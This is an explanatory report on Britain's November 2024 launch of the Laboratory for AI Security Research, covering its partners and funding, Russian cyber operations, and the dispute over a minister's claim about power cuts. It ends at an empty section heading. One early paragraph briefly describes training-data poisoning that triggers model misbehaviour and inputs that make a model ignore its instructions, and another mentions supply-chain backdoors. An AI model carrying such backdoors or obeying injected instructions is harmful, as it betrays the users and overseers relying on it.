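# The announcement of the UK Laboratory for AI Security Research at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference, November 2024

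## What was announced on 25 November 2024

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a British research partnership between government bodies, universities and a private company. Pat McFadden, then the cabinet minister responsible for national security, announced it on 25 November 2024 in a speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference in London, with about £8.22 million of initial public funding. McFadden told the delegates that Britain had to stay ahead in a "new AI arms race". He spent three sentences on the laboratory and most of the speech on Russian cyber attacks on Ukraine and the countries that support it.

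Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security* includes one partner's definition of AI security, which is defending AI models, and the applications and systems around them, against adversaries who want to steal data, disrupt operations or do damage. Some of this is ordinary cyber security, since models run on computers that people can break into, but some attacks are specific to machine learning. An attacker can add corrupted examples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves when triggered, or word an input so that the model ignores its instructions. Specialists call these attacks adversarial machine learning. Plexal describes LASR's mission more broadly, as mitigating risks "to and from AI", which also covers people who use AI to attack something else, for instance by writing malicious software faster. McFadden talked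 about attackers who use AI, but the research plans leaned towards protecting AI systems themselves.

### The conference and the minister

NATO held its first annual Cyber Defence Conference in Berlin on 9 November 2023. Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, stressed the value of bringing together senior political, military and technical decision-makers from the member states (NATO, 2023). The Record's *NATO allies express support for collective response to cyberattacks* noted that only the opening speeches and one panel were public. Britain was already due to host the next conference.

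The London meeting was therefore the second, and ran for two days at Lancaster House. The government also called it the first held in London, which is true only of this series. NATO's Cyber Defence Pledge Conference, a separate event, met in the city in May 2019. AI was already a subject for NATO's cyber officials then. According to Shephard Media's *NATO urges closer industry ties in cyber warfare fight*, Stoltenberg told that audience that AI was changing warfare as much as the industrial revolution had.

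McFadden's title was Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. The holder's formal duty is to administer the Duchy's estates and rents, according to the UK Government's *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*. In practice, prime ministers give the post to a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of the government. McFadden took the post in July 2024, when Labour returned to power, after a career that included more than a decade working for Tony Blair. Civil Service World lists his responsibilities as national security, resilience and civil contingencies, ethics in government, public appointments and oversight of all Cabinet Office policy. He has since moved to the Department for Work and Pensions, and the UK Government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists him as still there in July 2026.

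On 20 November, five days before the speech, news organisations reported that Ukraine had fired British-made Storm Shadow cruise missiles at targets inside Russia for the first time. The next day Russia launched a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and Vladimir Putin said on television that Russia felt entitled to strike military sites in countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against it. So when McFadden told the conference that Putin was "trying to deter our support for Ukraine with his threats", the audience had a recent example in mind. The timing also affected the coverage. On the morning of the speech, Alliance News' *UK spies to counter Russian cyber warfare threat with AI security lab* (2024) presented the laboratory as something British spies would use against Russia, which was much narrower than what the government was setting up.

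### Ten partners and £8.22 million

The terms of the launch come from a press release titled "UK and its allies must stay one step ahead in new AI arms race". The Cabinet Office and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) issued it jointly, as *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) reported. Two near-complete copies survive on trade sites. *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* (2024), published by ADS, the trade association for the aerospace and defence industries, describes McFadden's speech as upcoming. Defence Online has the same text with the speech in the past tense.

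In it the government named ten partners. Six belong to the British state:

- the FCDO, which is the foreign ministry;
- the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT);
- GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency;
- the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security;
- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence;
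- the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models and which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The other four are the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and Plexal, a London company that runs innovation programmes, several of them for the government. The count of ten includes some overlap, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ and the AI Safety Institute was part of DSIT.

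The government said it would look for "like-minded" foreign collaborators, beginning with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement between Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It announced no agreement with any of them that day.

The £8.22 million was an "initial" round of funding under what the government called a catalytic model, in which public money pays for the first stage and industry is meant to add more once there is something to invest in. The government invited companies to invest but named none that had agreed to.

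McFadden added in the speech that the money came from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across departments, at home and abroad. The fund replaced an older one for conflict and stability in April 2024 and is managed by a unit in the Cabinet Office, McFadden's own department. "Catalytic" is one of the fund's standing principles, but its meaning there is slightly different from that in the press release. In the Integrated Security Fund's *About us*, the word covers small activities that prepare for longer programmes. The annual report of the Integrated Security Fund (2025) more specifically describes programmes that try something out before government departments take it up at scale. The report adds that cyber security programmes have often drawn private money as well. If industry is expected to pay next, the laboratory's future depends on companies seeing a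 return, whereas funding from a department would depend on the next spending round.

This was a small grant by the fund's standards. The fund spent £965 million in the financial year 2024 to 2025, including £124.57 million on cyber and technology. Even if all of LASR's first round had fallen in that year, it would have been less than 7 per cent of the cyber and technology spending and under 1 per cent of the total.

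### A laboratory "at the University of Oxford"?

The press release suggested a network with no particular location, while the speech suggested a new institute in Oxford. In the government's published text, *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, McFadden launches "a new Laboratory for AI Security Research at the University of Oxford". He names no other partner and does not mention the catalytic model or the Five Eyes. The press release, in turn, omits the Integrated Security Fund.

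Plexal kept the phrase "at the University of Oxford" when it quoted McFadden in a statement that day. LASR (2024) ran the same quotation in a news item of the same date but replaced the phrase with a bracketed ellipsis. Nobody has publicly explained the cut. The most likely reason is that the consortium did not want its own website to describe it as part of a single member. Neither quotation exactly matches what McFadden said, since both join separate passages and include a sentence about NATO and AI from the press release.

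Another difference concerns what the laboratory was for. In the press release McFadden says that AI can amplify cyber threats but can also produce better defensive tools and help intelligence agencies to "collect, analyse, and produce more useful intelligence". That remark is missing from the delivered speech, where the laboratory's purpose shrinks to assessing AI's impact on national security. Some reporters used the remark regardless: TechRadar's *UK Government reveals all on its new bid to boost AI Security* attributes it to McFadden as part of the announcement. (The wording on power cuts changed between the advance extracts and the delivered speech too, with larger consequences.)

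Oxford's own account falls in between. The headline of the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* says the university will lead the research, while the first sentence gives it "a lead role" in collaboration with the Turing Institute and the government. The announcement lists eight partners and omits Dstl and the AI Safety Institute. It was online by 5 December, when the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2024) posted a notice of it. Professor David De Roure, Oxford's academic director for LASR, looked forward to "a collaborative research centre in Oxford", so McFadden's phrase had some basis. It was still wrong as a description of the whole laboratory, or at least a very loose shorthand, because the planned work was spread over four organisations and Oxford had charge of only part of it.

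### What the partners planned to do

The laboratory's four delivery partners were the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal. In *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*, Horton (2024) describes each partner's responsibilities as of December 2024.

Oxford had the most concrete plan. Five departments (Computer Science, Engineering Science, Physics, Statistics and the Mathematical Institute) would support a first cohort of ten doctoral students doing fundamental and applied research on the security of AI and machine learning. This range of departments suits the subject, which involves both the partly mathematical problem of proving that a model will behave within certain limits and the engineering problem of protecting the hardware and software it runs on. James Naismith, who headed the university's science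 division, described the aim as a rigorous understanding of the "security and reliability" of emerging AI systems.

Alongside the students, Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, under Sadie Creese, would study system-wide risks, particularly those in AI supply chains. Most organisations that build AI systems start with a model that someone else trained on data collected by a third party, and run it with software libraries and chips from other suppliers. A flaw or deliberate backdoor at any of these points can pass to everyone downstream, who may have no practical way of finding it. The centre also planned to study how well prepared countries are for AI-related cyber risks.

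The Turing Institute took on research into vulnerabilities in AI models, ways to detect tampering with them, and safeguards against malicious use. The work on safeguards is the clearest example in the launch plans of research on risks from AI as well as risks to it. LASR's later description of itself, *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, adds that the institute would run research programmes with other universities in Britain and in close allied countries.

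Queen's Belfast contributed its existing Centre for Secure Information Technologies, the national innovation centre for cyber security. It planned to add a "maker space" for combined cyber and AI work, where companies and academics could develop and demonstrate technology together and train people. The emphasis there was on security products that use AI rather than on securing AI itself.

Plexal's job was to bring in industry. It would find out what problems companies were having as they adopted AI, connect those companies with start-ups, investors and researchers, and help turn results into products. It had run similar schemes for the government before, including NCSC For Startups. Any private investment produced by the catalytic model would have to come through this work.

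There is much less information about the government partners' roles. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords in January 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was collaborating with LASR and the NCSC to understand how cyber security and AI security interact, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2025). His wording made the institute sound like an outside body, although the press release had named it as a member of the laboratory. Neither the press release nor the speech specified tasks for GCHQ, Dstl or the ministries.

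The word "launch" also overstated how far the laboratory had got by November. An MP asked whether it would be running in time to inform the Strategic Defence Review, the government's reassessment of the armed forces. Stephen Doughty, the Foreign Office minister who had attended the conference, replied on 11 December that the programme had "only just started its work", according to Parallel Parliament's *Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024). He did not say whether it would be ready in time for the review.

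### Where the money went, and for how long

The government announced a total of £8.22 million but did not publish how it would be split between the partners or how many years it would cover. It also did not name a director for the laboratory as a whole.

The Integrated Security Fund allocates money a year at a time, which makes it harder to tell what period the £8.22 million covered. The financial year in which McFadden spoke ended four months later, on 31 March 2025, but an Oxford doctorate takes three or four years. Either the allocation covered much more than the usual year, or the fund paid for the students in advance, or the later years of their research depended on money that nobody had yet promised.

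The doctoral students probably account for a modest share of the funding. Ten students would cost roughly £1 million over four years at ordinary research-council rates for British students (a stipend of about £19,000 a year and fees of about £5,000). Overseas students or supervisors' time would raise this estimate, but it suggests that most of the first round went on other things, such as staff, contracts, the Turing Institute's research and Plexal's programmes, in unknown proportions.

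### The incident response project

McFadden also used the speech to announce a smaller, £1 million project to help other countries respond to cyber attacks. According to the press release, the project would share expertise with allies. In the speech, McFadden said it would deal specifically with attacks on critical national infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water and hospitals whose failure would seriously harm a country. The help would be available to countries outside NATO as well as to NATO allies.

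The Foreign Office gave practical details of the project to The Record, which calls it the CIRC. The £1 million also came from the Integrated Security Fund and would pay for a private contractor to help victims after an attack. NATO members would get this help through the alliance's virtual cyber incident support capability, which NATO set up to channel offers of assistance after Iranian cyber attacks on Albania. Countries outside NATO could also receive it. The government had not published the contract, so it was unclear how many incidents £1 million would cover.

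## The government's case: Russian cyber attacks and an AI arms race

McFadden made a long argument about Russia before he turned to the laboratory. He said Russia was fighting on a second front line in Ukraine, "in cyberspace". It had attacked the electricity grid, airports and mobile networks, at times disabled Kyiv's air raid warnings, and spied on Ukrainian networks for military information. Over the previous year, he said, the attackers had extended this "hidden war" to NATO members and partners. He described three kinds of attacker: Russian military units, hacktivists (politically motivated hackers outside a state's forces), and criminal gangs that the Kremlin does not directly control but leaves alone as long as they do nothing against Putin's interests. He said they aimed to weaken the countries that support Ukraine and wear down their willingness to continue that support.

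He concluded from this that the allies should refuse to be intimidated and improve their defences by adapting to AI, helping each other respond to attacks, and getting businesses to "lock their own digital doors". He held up Ukraine as an example of a government working closely with industry under daily attack, and said that he and senior security officials would meet British companies within days. He also named China, North Korea and Iran as major threats, but discussed them only briefly.

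The strongest version of this argument is that if Russia wants to make support for Ukraine burdensome and unpopular, frequent small disruptions in many countries could do that, and the attackers can choose whichever ally or company is least prepared. That is a decent reason for joint defence even if every incident so far has been minor. But it depends on evidence that Russia was behind the attacks, or at least tolerated them, and that they were spreading.

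### Ukraine and Unit 29155

The claims about Ukraine are the best supported. *APT44* (Roncone, Black and colleagues, 2024), a report for Google's security company Mandiant, blames Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for nearly all the disruptive and destructive cyber operations against Ukraine over the previous decade. The report also describes how the unit, better known as Sandworm, helped Russian soldiers copy Signal and Telegram messages from phones captured on the battlefield, which fits what McFadden said about military espionage. His remark about cutting off communications "for millions at a time" probably refers to the December 2023 attack that knocked out the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service blamed Unit 74455 for that attack, according to the UK government's *Profile* (2025), a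 summary of GRU cyber operations.

McFadden's main example of a group attacking NATO members was a different part of the GRU, Unit 29155. The British government holds the unit responsible for the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury in 2018. On 5 September 2024, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published an advisory on the unit's hackers with American partners and agencies from Britain and eight other countries (NSA, 2024). It was the first time Britain had publicly blamed the unit for cyber attacks, according to the NCSC announcement reproduced in Security on Screen's *NCSC and allies uncover Russian military unit carrying out cyber attacks*.

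The advisory, CISA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, attributes two kinds of activity to the unit. In Ukraine, from January 2022, it used WhisperGate, malicious software that destroys data. Against NATO members, it defaced websites, stole and leaked data, and most of all searched for weaknesses. The FBI had recorded over 14,000 cases of "domain scanning", aimed at at least 26 NATO members and some other EU countries. Scanning means probing internet addresses for a way in, so the figure shows how widely the unit searched but not how often it broke in. McFadden's list of targeted sectors, which included energy and healthcare, closely follows the advisory's, but the agencies count a sector as targeted even if the unit only scanned it.

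The advisory supports McFadden on motive. Since early 2022 the hackers' main focus appears to have been disrupting aid to Ukraine. It gives much weaker support to the claim that Russia had widened its targets "in the last year", because the agencies date the unit's cyber operations to at least 2020. According to the UK government, the unit stole data that year from two ministries in Estonia, a NATO member, and failed to get into a third, though the public accusation did not come until 2024.

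It is also unclear how skilled these hackers were. The FBI assessed them as junior officers gaining experience under senior leadership, and according to the advisory they used publicly available tools and had help from criminals. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, called the unit "a capable cyber actor" in September 2024. By July 2025 the British government was calling it "ill-disciplined and haphazard". Both descriptions could be right, since careless hackers can still do a lot of harm with software that wipes computers.

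### Texas, South Korea and nine unnamed attacks

McFadden cited an attack on a Texas water plant as an example of the hacktivist threat. In January 2024 intruders interfered with the water systems of several small Texas towns. In Muleshoe, which has about 5,000 people, they made the system overflow before officials shut it down and switched to manual operation. The city manager said the disinfectant system was unaffected and the public was in no danger, according to the Associated Press' *Rural Texas towns report cyberattacks that caused one water system to overflow* (2024). A group calling itself Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) claimed responsibility. Security Affairs, covering American sanctions on two CARR members, reported that the group's limited hacking ability had prevented major damage.

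The attack showed that outsiders could operate physical equipment at a public utility in a NATO country, which is more serious than taking down a website. McFadden presented it as part of the hacktivists' "own personal campaigns", but there was already good reason to doubt that. Seven months before the speech, Roncone and colleagues reported that Google's threat analysts judged Sandworm to have "created and controlled" CARR. The analysts had traced the creation of the group's YouTube channel to infrastructure they attributed to Sandworm. CARR had also once used Telegram to claim an attack before Sandworm carried it out. But Mandiant could not independently verify the water intrusions or connect them to Sandworm, and the GRU could have run the group without ordering everything its members did.

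American prosecutors have since alleged that the GRU founded, funded and directed CARR, and that CARR's attacks on water systems in several states spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups*, December 2025). The allegations are in an indictment, and the defendant, Victoria Dubranova, pleaded not guilty. If the prosecutors are right, McFadden understated the Russian state's role in his own example.

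McFadden also said that criminals and mercenaries had attacked South Korea in response to its monitoring of North Korean troops sent to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. The South Korean president's office instead blamed "pro-Russian hacktivist groups" and described denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Some government and private sites went down briefly, with no serious damage, according to Reuters' *South Korea says pro-Russia groups responsible for cyberattacks after North's troop dispatch* (2024). The Record lists Z Pentest and NoName057(16) among the groups that claimed the attacks. Some of the hackers also said they had got into equipment at a warehouse storing Ukrainian grain.

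In the American cases, prosecutors treat Z-Pentest as another name for CARR, and they describe NoName057(16) as a "state-sanctioned" project that an organisation created by presidential order helped to run. McFadden classed these attackers as tolerated criminals, Seoul called them hacktivists, and the United States considers them at least partly state projects.

Allies can press Moscow to enforce its own laws against a gang it merely tolerates, but a group that the GRU directs calls for measures against the GRU. The British government has moved towards the view that the Russian state directs such groups. Its *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* accuses Russian intelligence agencies of giving criminals intelligence-gathering tasks, and Unit 29155 of working with a company called IMPULS to recruit hackers from universities. Britain imposed the sanctions on 13 July 2026,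 according to Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026). Those sanctioned include CARR's leader and one of its main hackers, whom the United States had sanctioned two years earlier.

McFadden's only figure for the scale of the attacks is hard to use. He said Russian state-aligned groups had "taken responsibility for at least nine separate cyberattacks of varying severity" against NATO states, but he did not list them or say what period he was counting. A claim of responsibility is also weaker evidence than an attribution, although Security Affairs reported that the groups had "executed" the nine attacks. Roncone and colleagues found that Sandworm used hacktivist channels partly to make the GRU look more capable through exaggerated claims. Nine is also oddly low, since CARR and NoName057(16) each claimed hundreds of attacks worldwide, according to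 the American indictments. McFadden was presumably counting only some of the claims, perhaps the more serious ones, but nobody can tell whether the total was rising without knowing which ones he counted.

The Mandiant report contains better evidence that Russia was widening its targets. GRU-linked hacktivist channels had mostly claimed attacks on Ukrainian organisations, but in January 2024 CARR posted videos of people manipulating the controls of Polish and American water utilities, and in March it claimed to have disrupted a French hydroelectric plant. The report describes Sandworm's October 2022 ransomware attack on logistics companies in Poland and Ukraine as a rare case of the unit deliberately disrupting a NATO member. Tampering with industrial equipment in NATO countries was therefore fairly recent, even if some of the claims were inflated. Attacks that flood websites with traffic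 had been going on for longer. The NCSC dates NoName057(16)'s activity to March 2022 and says that the group has repeatedly attempted such attacks on British local government.

McFadden also said that Russia had targeted Britain's media, telecoms, political institutions and energy infrastructure. He gave no incidents or dates to support any of these claims.

### The July 2025 attribution and Moscow's denials

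On 18 July 2025 Britain added to the public case by imposing sanctions on Units 29155, 26165 and 74455 of the GRU and on 18 of its officers. Breaking Defense's *UK, NATO accuse Russia’s GRU over malware created to ‘destablise’ Europe* (2025) reports that the government also blamed the GRU for malicious software called Authentic Antics. Canada backed Britain the same day in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting the United Kingdom* (2025).

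The most relevant new accusation was that Unit 26165 had spied on aid deliveries to Ukraine. The UK government said that between 2022 and 2024 the unit hacked internet-connected cameras near ports, railway stations, military sites and border crossings in Ukraine, Moldova and 11 NATO countries. This is stronger evidence for McFadden's account of Russia's aims than anything in his speech, because the purpose is fairly clear from the targets. But it was espionage with a military use, and it does not show that Russia was trying to turn the public against Ukraine, which McFadden had also said.

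The government also accused Unit 26165 of carrying out online reconnaissance of civilian shelters in Mariupol, including the city's theatre, on 15 March 2022. Russian forces struck the theatre the next day, killing civilians sheltering there. If the accusation is correct, cyber operations and physical attacks were much more closely connected than McFadden's separate "physical" and "cyber" realms suggest.

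The same government profile lists GRU operations against the German parliament and a French broadcaster in 2015, the Democratic Party in the United States in 2016 and Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017. Russia had therefore been attacking institutions in NATO countries for most of a decade before the speech, which makes the idea of a recent expansion harder to defend. The government also said it was unclear whether Unit 29155 coordinated its operations with the other two units, so the attacks may not have been a single campaign.

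Moscow denies carrying out cyber attacks. When Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018 for NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world from Ukraine, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov rejected the accusation as groundless. Outsiders cannot fully check such attributions, because governments publish technical traces but usually withhold the intelligence that ties them to a particular unit. But Google's analysts described their own technical evidence for the link between Sandworm and CARR, which a blanket denial does not explain.

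### From Russia to AI

AI was the first of the three remedies in McFadden's speech. He argued that it could do a great deal of good, but that nobody yet knew its full effects and enemies could turn it into a weapon. He said they were already looking at how to use it "on the physical and cyber battlefield" and would not hesitate to do so. One state had tried and others would follow, so Britain and its allies had to "stay one step ahead in this new AI arms race", and he offered the laboratory as the way to do this. He left out the press release's line about better defensive tools, which ADS preserves, although his argument depends on it if defenders are to stay ahead by using AI themselves.

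Doughty, the Foreign Office minister, made a more hopeful case in the press release. He said that to keep AI a force for good, "we need to understand its threats and its opportunities". He expected the laboratory to help Britain and its allies benefit from AI while "detecting, disrupting and deterring" adversaries who would use it against their security and prosperity. He did not mention Russia, and his reasons for the laboratory did not depend on the war in Ukraine.

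McFadden said that in 2023 the United States had, for the first time, publicly accused a state of using AI to help its malicious cyber activity. That state was North Korea. Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, made the accusation that October. The Korea Times (2023) quotes her as saying that North Koreans and "other nation-state criminal actors" had tried using AI to speed up their writing of malicious software and their search for vulnerable systems. VentureBeat instead has "nation-state and criminal actors", which affects whether Neuberger was accusing other governments or criminals connected with them. It also reported, more cautiously than McFadden, that this "appears to be" the first such public confirmation by an American official.

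McFadden's summary was mostly fair. He kept the point that the North Koreans had "attempted" to use AI, and Neuberger did not say in the quoted remarks that they had succeeded or harmed anyone. But McFadden left out the "other" actors. His line "North Korea is the first, but it won't be the last" makes sense as a remark about which state the United States had named, though it was already out of date as a description of who was experimenting with AI, since Neuberger had said that North Korea was not alone.

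Most of McFadden's evidence of a threat was about Russia, but his only example of a state using AI in cyber attacks was North Korea. He did not say that AI had played any part in the Russian operations he described. Public accounts of those operations mention scanning with freely available tools, flooding websites with traffic and tampering with remotely accessible water controls, all of which people can do without AI.

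The government could reasonably have replied that research takes years, so a laboratory that waited for a confirmed Russian attack using AI would start too late. The Russian examples could even have strengthened the case, because several of the attackers were not very skilled. If limited skill kept CARR from doing major damage in Texas, AI that supplied some of the missing skill would make the group more dangerous, even if its motives and targets stayed the same. McFadden did not make that connection. He moved from Russia to AI by discussing NATO's history of adapting to new threats, and left his audience to assume that the two dangers were related.

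## The dispute over "turn off the lights for millions"

Most of the criticism of McFadden's speech concerned two sentences about electricity. He told the conference that Russia could use a cyber attack to "turn off the lights for millions of people" and "shut down power grids". He said this in the passage about Ukraine, but British newspapers and broadcasters had been reporting it since the weekend as a warning about Britain.

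### From the Sunday Telegraph to Lancaster House

The Sunday Telegraph reported the story first. EMEA Tribune's *Putin ready to cripple Britain in cyber war*, which appears to be a copy of the Telegraph's report, opens by describing a wave of Russian attacks on Britain that could "turn out the lights for millions". It also attributes to McFadden, without quoting him directly, the stronger claims that Putin was "willing and capable" of such a strike and that there was an "imminent risk" of an attack on British infrastructure. The extracts that other outlets printed contain neither claim.

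Other outlets applied the warning to Britain. Sky News' *Russia ready to hit UK with wave of cyber attacks* (2024), which appeared just after midnight on Sunday 24 November, mentioned Britain and the lights in its opening sentence. According to a BBC story in The Financial Express' *Russia ready to wage cyber war on UK, thinks British minister* (2024), McFadden would say that the Kremlin could "target British businesses and leave millions without power". UNITED24 Media's *Russia Plans Large-Scale Cyberattack on the UK, Potentially Causing Blackouts* went further, stating that Russia "is planning" the attacks. Liz Kendall, then work and pensions secretary, repeated the line about a "hidden cyber war" on Sky that Sunday and urged businesses and individuals to protect themselves, according to Computing's *Government warns of looming Russian cyberattack threat*.

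Yet the extracts were about Ukraine. In the fullest version, printed by The Herald, the lines about power cuts are immediately followed by "This is the hidden war Russia is waging with Ukraine." The Telegraph copy and the Sky report both cut the quotation off before that sentence. Free Malaysia Today's *UK minister to accuse Russia of aggression in ‘cyber realm’*, which draws on excerpts that McFadden's ministry released on the Sunday, also presents power cuts as a Russian tactic in the Ukraine war.

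Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024), first published two days after the speech, noted that McFadden's remarks were about Ukraine. It left open whether he had changed them in response to criticism or the media had misreported them. The weekend reports answer most of that question. McFadden did not add the connection with Ukraine to get out of trouble, because it was in the extracts from the start. But he did change the text:

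| Advance extracts | Delivered speech |
|---|---|
| "It can shut down the power grids." | "It can shut down power grids." |
| "the hidden war Russia is waging with Ukraine" | "the hidden war Russia is waging in Ukraine" |
| "Russia is exceptionally aggressive and reckless in the cyber realm." | "the Russian aggressive and reckless cyber threat to NATO" |
| "could wreak havoc on our networks" | "could wreak havoc" |

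Most of the changes make the speech slightly milder. In the delivered text, McFadden also says that "we will not be intimidated" and that the activity of the criminal and hacktivist groups "isn't something new". The Record's *UK minister criticized over ‘hyperbolic’ speech on Russia’s cyber capabilities* pointed out that the second remark seemed inconsistent with his claim that the same groups had stepped up their attacks in the last year. A late insertion would explain this, since in the extracts the passage begins by calling the groups unpredictable. Nobody has publicly said who made the changes or why, but if McFadden was responding to critics, it is strange that he kept the sentence they disliked most.

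The order of the passages is harder to explain. In the Telegraph copy, McFadden's list of British targets, which includes energy infrastructure, comes immediately before the passage on power cuts, and GB News prints the two as one continuous quotation. In the delivered speech, the list comes later, after the remark about Ukraine. Either the Telegraph rearranged the extracts, or the government's own draft put the mention of British energy next to the power cuts. The list was not new, since Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, had said in 2017 that Russia had attacked Britain's media, telecoms and energy sectors, as Verdict reported.

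Headline writers had some excuse, because a statement about what Russia "can" do is not obviously limited to one country, especially when a British minister makes it to a NATO audience. Computer Weekly used the headline *Russian threat actors poised to cripple power grid, UK warns*, although its article quotes the delivered passage in full, including the words about Ukraine.

### What the critics objected to

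Jamie MacColl, a cyber research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, told The Record that the claim was "not grounded in reality" and probably came from a misunderstanding of what offensive cyber operations can do. Kevin Riehle, a lecturer at Brunel University London and a former American counterintelligence analyst, called the speech "ridiculous", though The Record does not give his reasons. Louise Marie Hurel, another RUSI fellow, objected to the idea of a "one-click, nationwide shutdown". That is a stronger claim than McFadden made, since he spoke of millions of people rather than the whole country and did not say it would be easy.

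MacColl and Hurel also argued that such language helps Russia. Russian intelligence wants to create panic, MacColl said, so a minister who exaggerates Russian capabilities "does Russia's job for it". Worries about disinformation were prominent in the expert reaction, according to RUSI's *Experts Urge Sober Assessment of Russian Hacking* (2024). Chatham House placed the speech in a tradition of "cyber doom" warnings that began in the United States in the early 1990s with phrases like "cyber-Pearl Harbor". It argued that such warnings usually produce fear rather than preparation.

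This argument is plausible, particularly because Russian hackers already exaggerate their successes. But the critics offered no evidence that McFadden had frightened anyone, and their concern applies more to the headlines than to the speech. He is still partly responsible for the headlines, because his ministry chose which extracts to release.

MacColl told Computer Weekly that the speech was probably meant to "galvanise action" among allies less inclined to take the Russian threat seriously, and to make British companies strengthen their defences. Alarming language might well help with a reluctant government while doing harm at home, a trade-off MacColl partly acknowledged. He still thought McFadden had gone too far, and compared him with Gavin Williamson, a former Conservative defence secretary who had warned, also in the Telegraph, that a Russian cyber attack could cause "thousands and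 thousands and thousands of deaths" (quoted in ITPro's *Russian cyber attack would cripple UK infrastructure, warns defence secretary*). The comparison seems a little harsh, since McFadden predicted no deaths and Russian hackers had actually caused power cuts.

James Sullivan, who directed RUSI's cyber research, said that the "Hollywood scenario" distracted people from harm that was "gradual and insidious", an objection that would hold even if a huge blackout were possible. A ransomware attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, a company that provides pathology services to the NHS, supports his point. It caused no blackout, but it made two London hospital trusts postpone more than 800 planned operations and 700 outpatient appointments. Nearly 100 cancer treatments were delayed in one six-day period. The suspected attacker was Qilin, a Russian criminal gang. The Telegraph article gives these figures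 well below its discussion of power cuts, and McFadden did not mention the attack in his speech.

The Record also complained that McFadden blurred the difference between the Russian state, criminals and hacktivists. It recalled that Oliver Dowden, his Conservative predecessor, had spoken in 2023 of "Wagner-like cyber groups", although ransomware gangs after money are not much like a mercenary army. McFadden described the groups separately in places, but he also lumped criminals and hacktivists together as Russia's "unofficial army". The criticism of his wording was fair, but it looks weaker when applied to the hacktivists, given later American allegations that the GRU founded and directed one of their groups.

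MacColl's colleague Dan Marks, RUSI's research fellow for energy security, disagreed with him about the warning. "I don't think it's hyperbole," Marks said in remarks reproduced in RUSI's *‘Russia can turn the lights off’* (2024). He added that the British grid was "pretty resilient" and designed to cope with stresses and threats, though Russia could still do damage. In RUSI's *The true cost of cyber attacks on UK business* (2025), MacColl says the grid probably has enough spare capacity to deal with a cyber incident. The two seem to hold similar views of the British grid, and their disagreement is over whether McFadden described Russia's capabilities fairly.

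### Power cuts in Ukraine

The answer depends on which claim one takes from the sentence. It is well established that Russia has cut off electricity by cyber attack. The claims that it could do so to millions of people, or in Britain, each need separate evidence.

In the best-known case, in December 2015, hackers took control of the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 30 substations went offline and 230,000 residents lost power, according to Verdict. Other accounts give a similar number of customers rather than residents, and one customer can be a whole household, so the number of people affected may have been considerably higher. The outage lasted between one and six hours, until engineers went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which was possible because the equipment still worked without the computers.

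In December 2016 the attackers hit a transmission substation near Kyiv, this time using malicious software that could itself send commands to the switches. Part of the capital lost power, amounting to about a fifth of the city's consumption at that time of night. There is no reliable count of the customers affected. Engineers again switched to manual control and restored all the power in a little over an hour.

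The best evidence for "millions" is a failed attack on Ukraine's power grid in April 2022. The Verge's *Ukraine says it stopped a Russian cyberattack on its power grid* reported that Ukrainian officials and security analysts stopped an attempt to shut down substations with a revamped version of specialised grid malware. The security company ESET thought the likely attacker was Sandworm, the GRU unit. Ukrainian officials said about two million people would have lost electricity if the attack had worked. This is the victim's estimate of a hypothetical outcome, but it gives McFadden's figure some basis.

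Six months later Sandworm did cause a power cut. The disruption took place on 10 and 12 October 2022 and coincided with mass missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Used OT Attack to Disrupt Power in Ukraine*, which covers a Mandiant investigation. Mandiant did not disclose how many customers were affected, how long they were without power or how the utility restored it. Even if it had, the missile strikes would make the effect of the hacking hard to isolate.

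No Russian cyberattack with published figures has come close to cutting off a million customers. "Hundreds of thousands, for a few hours" would have been a fair summary of what Russia had achieved by November 2024. McFadden's sentence also gave no duration, which matters at least as much as the number of people, since most households can manage an evening without electricity but not a week in winter.

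Russia has also had a more reliable way to cut off Ukraine's electricity, which is to strike its energy infrastructure. At the beginning of December 2026, these strikes left some people in Kyiv with only two or three hours of power a day. Pro-Russian hackers attacked the city's electricity distributor that same week, but only replaced its homepage with a propaganda image, as Antoniuk reported in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (2026). There was no sign that they had affected the supply, although residents lost the site they used to check when their power would be on.

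### Poland in December 2025

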